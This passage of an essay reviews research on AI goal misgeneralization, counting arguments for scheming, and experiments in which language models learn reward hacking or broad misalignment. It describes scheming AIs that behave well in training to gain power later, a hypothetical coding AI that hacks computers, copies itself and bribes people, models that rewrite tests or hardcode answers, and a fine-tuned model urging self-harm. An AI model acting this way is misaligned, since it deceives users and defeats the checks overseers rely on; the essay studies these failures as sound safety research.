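| Moves at random unless it happens on a path it has memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever the goal is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. The trajectory in the second row, which imitates the mouse that runs to the corner, is millions of times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The third row's trajectory imitates a capability failure and is slightly more probable under the device mixture. So the test separates the two kinds of failure as intended.

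The test also avoids the triviality of the all-purpose utility function, because it considers only simple rewards. But it still tests only how behavior can be described, not how the script produces it. The second script could work out the shortest path afresh at every step, or it could follow arrows drawn on every square in advance, without comparing any options as it moves. Both versions would follow the same trajectory, so the test would give the same result for both.

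Letting devices see their exact position, so that the arrows counted as a device, would make little difference. With four directions and 400 squares, there are 4^400 possible sets of arrows. If all are equally plausible at first, a given path through 20 different squares has a probability of (1/4)^20, about one in a trillion. The agent mixture spreads its weight over only about 400 target squares, so it would normally still give the path a much higher probability. This is because "heading for that square" is a much shorter description than a full set of arrows. A short description helps predict where something will go next, but it doesn't show how the thing works.

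The test is also hard to use outside a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights over goals are difficult to choose and that the sums soon become too large to calculate. They calculated the sums only for the scripts, so their view that the CoinRun and maze agents acted in a goal-directed way is based on how those agents behaved in the games.

Shah and colleagues define the failure without this test. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the idea that we can treat a thing as having goals when doing so helps predict what it does. On their provisional definition, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing the task if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system in a new situation has the capabilities that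 the intended goal requires but behaves consistently with some other goal. As with the pneumonia classifier, the system need not represent a goal internally.

Both papers state that the failure doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues write that it can occur without explicit search. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the failure from mesa-optimization and say that their experiments do not demonstrate the latter. They allow, though, that a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization could make the two equivalent. They also describe the reverse case, a mesa-optimizer that has the right objective but pursues it by bad means. For example, a system that aims only at accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling ones.

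### What a maximizer does with a small error

Neither claim A nor claim B mentions a maximizer, and the evidence for them so far comes from systems that nobody has shown to contain one. Claim C is different because much of the case for catastrophe has relied on the idea that a maximizer will push a slightly wrong goal to an extreme.

Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal could reach "arbitrarily bad states", citing *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several features of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. They work out the conditions under which a machine that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective makes the person worse off without limit. The machine gives up any amount of what its objective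 leaves out to get a little more of what the objective includes.

In a made-up example of this pattern, a system has 12 units of water a day to divide among a grower's tomatoes, cucumbers and household. The grower needs water for all three, so the real score is the three amounts multiplied together. The system's score multiplies only the amounts for the tomatoes and cucumbers.

| Tomatoes | Cucumbers | Household | System's score | Grower's score |
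|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

In the first row, two units are going to waste. Using them raises both scores, and the second row is the best the grower can do. A system that stopped there because 16 was good enough would have served the grower perfectly. A maximizer continues to the last row, where the household has no water. (The grower's score cannot fall below zero here. For losses without limit, the scale must have no lowest point.)

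Not every error is dangerous in a maximizer's hands. Suppose a learned score U′ never differs from the real score U by more than ε, in any situation at all. Let *s*′ be the best situation according to U′ and *s*\* the best according to U. Then

U(*s*′) ≥ U′(*s*′) − ε ≥ U′(*s*\*) − ε ≥ U(*s*\*) − 2ε.

A perfect maximizer of the learned score therefore loses at most 2ε. But this bound requires the two scores to be close everywhere, including in strange situations that only a powerful system would bring about. Training examples can confirm this closeness only for the situations they cover, as with "follow *b*" in the greenhouse.

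### Grace's doubts

Grace questions both parts of the argument for catastrophe: that advanced AI will maximize, and that its goals will be far enough off to matter.

Grace agrees with Heylighen that no physical system could be a true utility maximizer, and says every real system with something like a goal is at best a "pseudo-agent". Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a thermostat that also operates the windows is further along, and one that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is much further along. Grace imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more of a maximizer.

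Grace is also unsure whether customers would pay for the strongest maximizers. If a maximizer does terrible things whenever its goal is slightly wrong, people who can't state their goals exactly have a reason to buy a system that maximizes less. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace argues that the error in an AI's goals may be small enough not to matter. People's values differ, and most people do not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. Grace compares learning values with learning faces. Someone who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, and someone who writes down human values might forget something equally important, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the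 nose. Grace accepts that this argument fails if training produces a mesa-optimizer that only pretends to have the intended goal, because its real goal could then be almost anything.

The comparison with faces also depends on the system not being a maximizer. An image generator produces faces like those in its training data. A maximizer would instead search for the picture that scores highest on some learned measure of "facelikeness", and that picture may not resemble any face in the training data. A learned measure can be accurate enough for producing ordinary examples and still be badly wrong at its extremes. So Grace's case that small errors are tolerable is strong for systems that imitate but much weaker for systems that search hard for a maximum.

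Grace adds that even a maximizer needs long-term goals to be dangerous. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend time accumulating resources.

### Harm without a maximizer

Even if Grace is right that real systems will be pseudo-agents, they could still be harmful. Humans, for example, have driven many other species to extinction, and an online discussion of *Reinforcement learning does not select for reward maximising agents in general* mentions them as goal-directed beings that are not expected-utility maximizers. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

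Much simpler systems can do damage on a smaller scale. The tree-cutting agent destroyed its forests, and its designers did not need to assume that it compared possible futures. In the water example, a rule could also reach the last row without having an objective or comparing anything. It would only need to take half a unit from the household each day and share it between the crops until nothing was left, with nobody stopping it.

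A maximizer also searches for new ways to get more of what it maximizes. Two hypothetical cases from Shah and colleagues show the difference. In the first, an AI learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants, and it acquired the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The AI falsely tells her that she can't catch COVID if she is vaccinated, and she agrees to go out. The AI is persuasive and could do Alice real harm, but it is doing much the same job as before.

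In the second, programmers train an AI to write code, and it learns to pursue their clicks on the button that accepts its work. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. After the AI has learned far more about the world, it finds better ways, such as breaking into other computers to run copies of itself, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to click. Shah and colleagues say that this story is quite implausible as written, though they know of no technical reason that would rule out such a catastrophe. The coding AI need not be an ideal maximizer. But unlike a system of fixed responses, which would have gone on writing code, it has to look for more effective ways to get clicks and take them even when they are nothing like what it did in training.

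How much searching people will want from AI depends on the task. Fixed responses may be enough to tidy a house. But a machine that can reliably do something nobody yet knows how to do must find a new method, however it works inside. Many methods of doing difficult things involve getting money, computing power or influence over people. Grace's argument about milder products is weaker for these tasks because a milder product might not be able to do them, though customers could still decide to go without.

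### Aiming for refusal

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares. He grants that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right and optimizes for them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly worthless by human standards. He also thinks it quite plausible that current training methods give AIs strange, inhuman motives. But he argues that people need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power, and that they don't need one whose long-term goals they would trust with the future.

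Such an AI would judge actions directly, as well as their results. Carlsmith's example is a person who won't lie now, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later, so they aren't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or even in their own lifetime. An AI could refuse to seize power in the same way, even when power would help it with its task. Its reasons for refusing might be odd, as long as it refused whenever it had a real opportunity. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

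Carlsmith also finds a gap in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over the world, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The AI may also be averse to the methods it would need to use, or to the consequences of failing. A small reason for takeover is decisive only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI, and people can increase the downside by restricting what the AI can do.

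An AI that refuses on principle is not maximizing one unchanging scale of outcomes. Carlsmith is very sceptical that coherence arguments rule out an advanced AI like this, though some writers have thought they do. A refuser can have consistent preferences at each moment, and the coherence theorems do not require those preferences to stay the same over time. Even if refusing puts the AI at a disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage matters. People who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charm than from making themselves immune to every possible sequence of bad trades.

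Carlsmith takes a more practical worry seriously. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results with determination, and any rule against certain actions will get in the way of those results. An AI told to make money without breaking the law will make less whenever breaking the law would pay. If it is very good at finding ways to make money, it may find one that the rule just fails to prohibit and that is nearly as bad, a problem known as the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Carlsmith also admits that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than humans to turn down power for strange reasons, and if people end up doing so, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.

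Carlsmith's proposal makes catastrophe less automatic, but it still depends on what the AI learns. "Never seize power" and "never seize power while the trainers can still stop you" may fit the same training examples, just as "follow *a*" and "follow *b*" did. The AI's refusal to seize power has to hold in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but not in every conceivable one, which is a much weaker requirement than getting its long-term goals exactly right. Carlsmith is hopeful partly because the good behaviour of current systems has carried over fairly well to situations somewhat unlike their training, but that success needs an explanation if so many rules fit the examples.

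## If so many rules fit, why do trained systems so often generalize as intended?

Neural networks recognize speech from people whose voices were not in the training data, and language models follow instructions that no trainer thought of. If a wrong rule were likely just because so many rules fit the examples, these systems should fail almost every time. Anyone who defends claim B, that a learner will probably adopt a wrong rule, has to explain why these systems so often work as intended.

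The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a sweeping version of the argument from numbers in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that a language model can face endlessly many prompts and situations, so the number of functions it could learn, meaning complete rules that give an output for every input, is practically infinite. He compares "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Both fit all the data from before that date. Arvan concludes that safety tests can provide only an illusion of success and that researchers who try to align AI are attempting the impossible.

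The date has passed, but a later one would work just as well. The lying function is much like "grue", and it does establish claim A. Arvan is also right that how a model behaves with simulated power in a test may not predict what it would do with real power. But he gives no reason to expect training to produce the lying function rather than the honest one. People can't prove that an honest colleague won't start lying next January either, but they have good evidence about which colleagues to trust. Arvan proposes managing AI as societies manage people, with policing and incentives.

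### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a more careful argument, which Joe Carlsmith discussed in his report *Scheming AIs*. A *scheming* AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. According to this argument, an AI that earns high rewards without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

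Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do anything on new inputs. On this argument, there are "more" networks that overfit, so one should expect training to produce one of those.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

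19,999^100,000,000,

which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those removes only about 4,300 of the digits, and almost none of the remaining functions get even half of the other problems right. Yet the trained networks did generalize to problems they had not met.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why training so often works as intended. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for fitting the training data while doing badly on other data. The poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right, but less than 53% of the test examples, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained normally scored 98.5% on the test. The poisoned networks' parameters were mostly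 quite close to that network's, so normal training had passed near many bad solutions and ended at a good one.

### Equally likely among what?

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But someone who applied it to every position in which a die could come to rest would expect to see dice balanced on their corners.

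*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a line is drawn at random across the circle. The question is how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If "random" means choosing both ends of the line at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
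- If it means choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line at right angles to the radius there, the answer is 1/2.
- If it means choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, and the question gives no reason to prefer one method over another. The post's author thinks that counting possible AI goals has the same defect, though such a count may still be weak evidence. One reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of counting. In reply, the author compared this to evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection made legs common anyway.

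In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments for inevitable AI doom with creationist calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance. Developers don't pick minds at random, just as evolution doesn't assemble proteins at random, because they start from human data and earlier systems. This is a good reply to anyone who treats training as a random draw, but a process that isn't random can still produce something its makers don't want.

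Carlsmith doubted that the failure of one counting argument discredits the others. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Then you learn that Bob played golf the week before, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. If you had guessed by counting, you would have wrongly picked the cinema, but that error tells you little about where he ate on Saturday. Evidence about Bob's tastes would help. In the same way, Carlsmith argued, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if it reveals a bias in training that also works against schemers.

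He is right about what evidence is needed, but counting works well for restaurants. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people eat in them, so their number is some evidence of where a stranger is likely to go. The number of functions that fit a dataset has no such connection to how training works.

### Counting settings instead of rules

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had published two papers based on counting arguments, read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and wrote a memo arguing that people were wrong to count functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings of the parameters can compute the same function. So one would need to know what share of the settings leads to each kind of behaviour.

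The tomato robot is simple enough to check. Give it a tiny network that multiplies each of the three facts (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight, adds the results, and picks the fruit if the total is at least 2. Each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 settings. Sixteen settings fit the June labels. (That this is also the number of rules that fit is a coincidence.) But these settings compute only ten different rules:

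| Rule | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Follow *a* (pick what is ripe) | 3 |
| Follow *b* (pick what hangs low) | 3 |
| Either *a* or *b* | 2 |
| When *a* and *b* disagree, pick only in the shade | 2 |
| Six other rules | 1 each |
| The remaining six rules | 0 |

A random choice among the settings that fit would produce "follow *a*" three times in sixteen, compared with once in sixteen if every rule were equally likely. So even before training, the network has an inductive bias towards rules that depend on a single fact, because it can compute them in several ways.

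Louis (2024) describes two hypotheses about real networks. The first is that the map from parameters to functions is exponentially biased towards simple functions, and that this bias helps networks generalize. The second is that this map is the main source of inductive bias, with the training algorithm making only small corrections. To test the second, researchers compare the probability that training on a dataset *S* ends with a function *f* to the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute *f*, given that they fit *S*. For the tiny tomato network and "follow *a*", the second probability is 3/16. If the two probabilities are close for real networks, training behaves much like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit *S*.

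Carlsmith cites experiments by Mingard in which a network's random starting parameters tended to favour simpler functions. These support the first hypothesis, though he hadn't looked into them in depth. Others doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* questions whether random parameters that fit the data would generalize as well as trained networks do. *Singular learning theory* offers a mathematical account of why some solutions occupy more of a network's parameter space than others, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that real networks don't meet its assumptions well enough for it to apply directly. So there is support for a bias toward something like simplicity, but developers can't yet use these theories to calculate which rule a large network will learn from a given dataset.

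"Simple" also needs a definition. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. One is the length of the shortest program that would do the same job as the network, which depends on the programming language. The other is the number of parameters the network uses for that job, which is hard to measure. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because one thinks it likely, since that would make it trivially true that training favours simple rules.

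### When the simple rule is the wrong one

In the tiny network, "follow *a*" and "follow *b*" have three settings each. They must tie because the network treats its first two inputs identically. A preference for simplicity makes more complicated rules less likely, but it does not favor either of two equally simple ones.

With a camera, the network would probably learn the wrong rule. It would have to allow for shadows, leaves and the colour of the evening light to judge ripeness, but might need only the fruit's position in the picture to judge height. The same tendency that keeps a network from memorizing its examples could then lead it to the proxy, height. This is also a plausible explanation of the CoinRun result, since "go right" requires less of a network than "find the coin, wherever it is, and go there".

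People may not notice the simple pattern a network learns. Image classifiers make strange mistakes when someone alters a picture in ways that people can hardly see. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these mistakes often come from features that help predict the label but mean nothing to a human viewer. In those cases, the network has learned a real pattern that its designers did not intend.

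Belrose and Pope claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as people want, since otherwise deep learning would have no economic value. A commenter objected that the bias has little to do with what people want, and that people have become good at guessing how a network will generalize. When a system goes wrong, its developers work out what was missing from the data, collect more, and try again. A defender of their essay answered that people also designed the architectures, that brains work on similar principles, and that people and networks learn from the same world. These points could all be true, but the success of finished products is weak evidence about first attempts, because developers have already fixed the failures they found.

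### From scheming to ordinary mistakes

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a bad argument isn't enough to support that estimate, but they also give other reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue that it could now escape. They left the details for a later essay. Turner drew more cautious conclusions, saying that he was not arguing that making AI safe is easy and that he remained worried about people who build autonomous agents on purpose.

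Belrose and Pope's case is weaker for ordinary misgeneralization. The addition problems and the tests of the poisoned networks mostly show success on new examples of a familiar kind, and a robot that follows *b* also succeeds on new June tomatoes. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on familiar data is an excellent predictor of performance on data that look fairly different. But it can be a good predictor even if every model does much worse on the different data, as long as the models that were best on the familiar data are still the best.

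An example from Belrose and Pope shows how a system could fail at its task without scheming. A hospital's planning system generates many possible plans with a language model and uses a classifier to choose the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Belrose and Pope argue that even with an enormous number of candidate plans, the system would not blackmail the management or hack a server. Instead, it might choose a plan in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They may well be right that this isn't scheming, but the patients still wouldn't get their surgery.

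Belrose and Pope also discuss a frog that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used in an argument against the theory of natural selection. A frog that snaps at small black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies if most of the dots around it are flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two the frog was aiming at, and that selection could not settle it. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. On their view, training only has to produce a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet, which is an easier task than Fodor supposed.

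This may resolve Fodor's puzzle about what a frog really wants, but a frog that snaps at black dots will still catch mostly pellets where most of the dots are pellets. Whatever one's view of goals, "follow *a*" and "follow *b*" are different patterns of behaviour, and they lead to different actions in August. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which of the patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and the answer is most of what one would want to know for claim B.

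### The argument over the coin

In a later exchange below the essay, Zack M. Davis, a regular writer on LessWrong, pointed out that putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the CoinRun levels had largely fixed the agent. If counting policies were the right way to reason, this should not have worked, because astronomically many strange policies would have matched those levels too and then done something else in new ones. Training didn't find those policies, which seem to be more complicated than "get the coin".

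Another commenter replied that nobody serious counts every rule equally. This commenter argued that even if rules are weighted by any reasonable measure of what neural networks favour, those that fit the data and generalize in unwanted ways still vastly outweigh those that generalize as intended. Davis asked why the same argument would not also rule out working image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English.

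The tiny tomato network shows how both could be partly right. We can add two pictures to the June data. In one, a worker marks a ripe fruit hanging high in the shade as "pick". In the other, a worker marks an unripe fruit hanging low in the shade as "leave". The table gives the chance that the network ends up with "follow *a*".

| How one counts | June only | With the first picture | With both pictures |
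|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule that fits is equally likely | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Every setting that fits is equally likely | 3/16 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

With the June data alone, thirteen of the sixteen settings give an unwanted rule, even though no single rule is more likely than the intended one. So a system that prefers simple rules can still learn a wrong one most of the time. But with that preference, two well-chosen pictures make the intended rule more likely than not, a far higher chance than counting rules would predict. The result in a large network depends on the actual weights, which neither commenter could supply. The corner-seeking mouse needed a much larger share of corrective levels than the coin case did, so the coin result may not generalize.

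Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a different defence of counting, building on a point by Evan Hubinger. In a fixed amount of memory, a shorter program leaves more space free, and that space can contain anything, so more settings of the memory produce the shorter program. Counting settings is therefore equivalent to favouring simplicity, and neither predicts overfitting. But Byrnes added that "pursue helpfulness" takes longer to specify than "pursue whatever happens to be stored in this slot", and most of what could be in the slot would be bad. An AI with a bad goal in the slot would still score well in training if it were capable enough to realize that good behaviour served that goal.

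That last condition limits the argument to schemers. Byrnes agreed that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of such a plan, and that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence for doom. An agent that can't plan to deceive has to earn its reward by pursuing its own goals, which eliminates most arbitrary goals and leaves those correlated with reward in training.

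### Are human categories simple?

Yudkowsky's smiley argument depends on the idea that the intended category is complicated and the rival is simple. In 2012 a contributor to LessWrong suggested that this could change once a system knows enough about the world. The suggestion uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. The complexity of *x* for a system that already has *y* is then roughly

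K(*x* | *y*) = K(*x* + *y*) − K(*y*),

where *x* + *y* means the two together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing "the expression of a happy person" from scratch takes 10,000 bits, while describing "anything containing this curved shape" takes only 500. A learner that starts from nothing and prefers short descriptions will choose the shape. Now suppose the learner has already compressed a huge collection of photographs, letters and historical records. To do this well, it needed the concepts of a person and of happiness, because they explain so much of what the records contain. If describing the happy expression now takes only 30 more bits, it may be the simpler of the two categories.

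No program can compute K exactly, and the contributor did not recommend building an AI this way. But the contributor identified a point that the example of eleven labelled pictures in "Magical Categories" omits, that a learner with rich knowledge does not have to extract a whole category from a few examples. The contributor added that if machines did learn such categories, this would be strong evidence against the molecular smiley scenario.

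Carlsmith's report includes a rough estimate of how many parameters a modern network uses to represent a human concept. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even a schemer would need the concept to deceive anyone, so the model would need those parameters whatever its goal. Goals could still differ in how many extra parameters it takes to make the model pursue a concept it already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to single out any of them, and at one parameter per bit that is one part in twenty billion of the model.

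Carlsmith offers these figures tentatively, and he doubts that networks really store goals as pointers to entries in a list. If he is roughly right, simplicity is weak evidence about which of its concepts a model will pursue. The intended goal would not have the disadvantage Yudkowsky attributed to it, but it would have little advantage over a well-known rival such as "whatever the raters approve of".

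### Knowing and acting

Language models have now passed a version of Yudkowsky's test. Many years after "Magical Categories" appeared, Turner commented that he had asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and the model did not mistake it for what people want. He thought this counted against the essay's central point, and that Yudkowsky had relied on the vast number of possible concepts and underestimated the inductive biases of learners.

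Paul Crowley replied that the essay had never predicted such a failure. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly will tell them what they want to hear, and an AI that couldn't work out what people approve of would be incompetent. On this view, the danger is an AI that knows what people mean and pursues something else. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in his 2006 exchange with Hibbard.

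Another commenter found this too generous to the essay, because "answers that people rate highly" is a complicated human category that nobody can fully specify by example. If a model has learned it well enough to satisfy people on questions its trainers never thought of, then examples can transmit such a category. This criticism of the essay's claim about learning seems right. Hibbard's prediction that capable machines would pick up human categories looks much more plausible than it did in 2006.

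Learning the category is enough for a model that labels pictures, because the label is the behaviour its users care about and there is no second step at which the model could fail to act on the concept. An agent also has to use the concept when it chooses what to do, and it can fail to do so without anything resembling deceit. In the mouse network that Mini and colleagues studied, the network tracked the cheese, but the mouse still sometimes ran to the corner.

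More knowledge could make the intended rule harder to single out, because a system that can model its trainers has more proxies it could learn. It can represent both "what is true" and "what the rater will believe is true". These agree on every question the raters judge correctly, but where the raters make a mistake, the second fits their labels better.

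## Do language models trained on good examples behave well elsewhere?

A direct test of the proposal needs a language model, a set of training examples that are all good, and a measurement of how the model behaves afterwards. Few experiments meet all three conditions. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues came close when they tried to make a model cheat by training it only on honest answers.

### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

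Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, including a wrong one. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass a test like this only by making an exception for those inputs, and the researchers counted any such exception as a hack.

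To produce the training data, the researchers had the model solve problems under a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They used it to tell the model to pass the tests even if this meant making exceptions, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only those without a hack, using another language model as a judge and then checking by hand, which left 146 answers. They then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o-mini on these, meaning they trained the finished model a little further.

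When the researchers left the instruction in place during this training, the model hacked less afterwards. When they removed the instruction and kept the answers, it hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though it had not trained on any hacks.

Each training answer contained written reasoning followed by an honest program, but the reasoning was often less honest. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to pass the incorrect test, then wrote the correct program anyway. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that the training had reinforced this reasoning along with the answers. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked.

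Training can make a model hack more often even when every training answer is honest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model considers an exception on 10% of problems and makes one in 80% of those cases, so it hacks 8% of the time. Training on the honest answers might make it consider an exception on 30% of problems but make one in only 40% of those cases, so it would hack 12% of the time. A model that started out considering exceptions on 80% of problems, and making them in 80% of those cases, would hack 64% of the time. If training brought those figures down to 50% and 40%, it would hack 20% of the time.

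The results from other models fit this pattern. After training on the same answers without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hacking rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it.

Some commenters did not find the result very surprising, because developers already do something similar on purpose. They generate answers with a helpful prompt, then train the model on them without the prompt, so that it behaves as if the prompt were there. Text written under a bad instruction could pass on that instruction's influence in the same way. Another commenter suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that she had found and removed two or three such answers, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

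More importantly, the researchers had not trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking did not rise after that training, the result would confirm their explanation. One commenter also distinguished the reasoning a model writes out from the computation inside it. Training makes the written words more likely, but it may do so by strengthening a different computation from the one that originally produced them.

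Azarbal and colleagues do not regard this result as underdetermination. The training and test problems came from the same distribution, and a model that had learned the training answers perfectly would never hack. Training on 146 examples moved the model only part of the way toward never hacking. The examples were also good only if one ignores their reasoning, which the model was learning to reproduce too. The researchers think it almost certain that this result does not explain why current leading models game tests. A likelier cause is that training rewarded those models for doing so.

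### One bad example in eighty

Developers often collect training examples from a stronger model and keep those that pass an automatic check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few cheating examples pass this check. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution. It could edit both, so it could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers could always work out whether it had really solved the puzzle, so they could count the cheating exactly.

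Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, fewer than 200, were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on the whole set, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test.

Before fine-tuning, the models hardly cheated. By the end of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same training and stayed near zero, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the data. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to rewrite the test in the puzzles, but on HumanEval it copied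 expected answers into its programs, so it had learned something broader than one specific way to cheat.

In this experiment, the model was trained on flawed data and then given flawed feedback that rewarded cheating. The researchers also tested good examples by removing every cheating solution before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, while keeping the same exploitable reward. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is encouraging, but the same model also hadn't learned to cheat when it was trained on that reward without fine-tuning first, so the clean examples may have preserved an honest tendency that was already there.

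Filtering does not always work this well. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) removed every answer labelled as a hack from ten reinforcement-learning runs, but hacking still emerged in four of them. This happened because the label did not cover answers that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem.

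### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Bad examples can have effects far outside their subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it in many models, often by training them on bad medical or financial advice.

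These examples were bad from the start, so they don't test the proposal directly. The breadth of the change is still a case of underdetermination, because a dataset of insecure code fits both "write insecure code" and "do harm whenever possible", and nothing in the data favours the broader rule. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work reporting that narrow harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misbehaviour than towards misbehaviour in one subject. A bias towards broad rules could help when the training examples are good.

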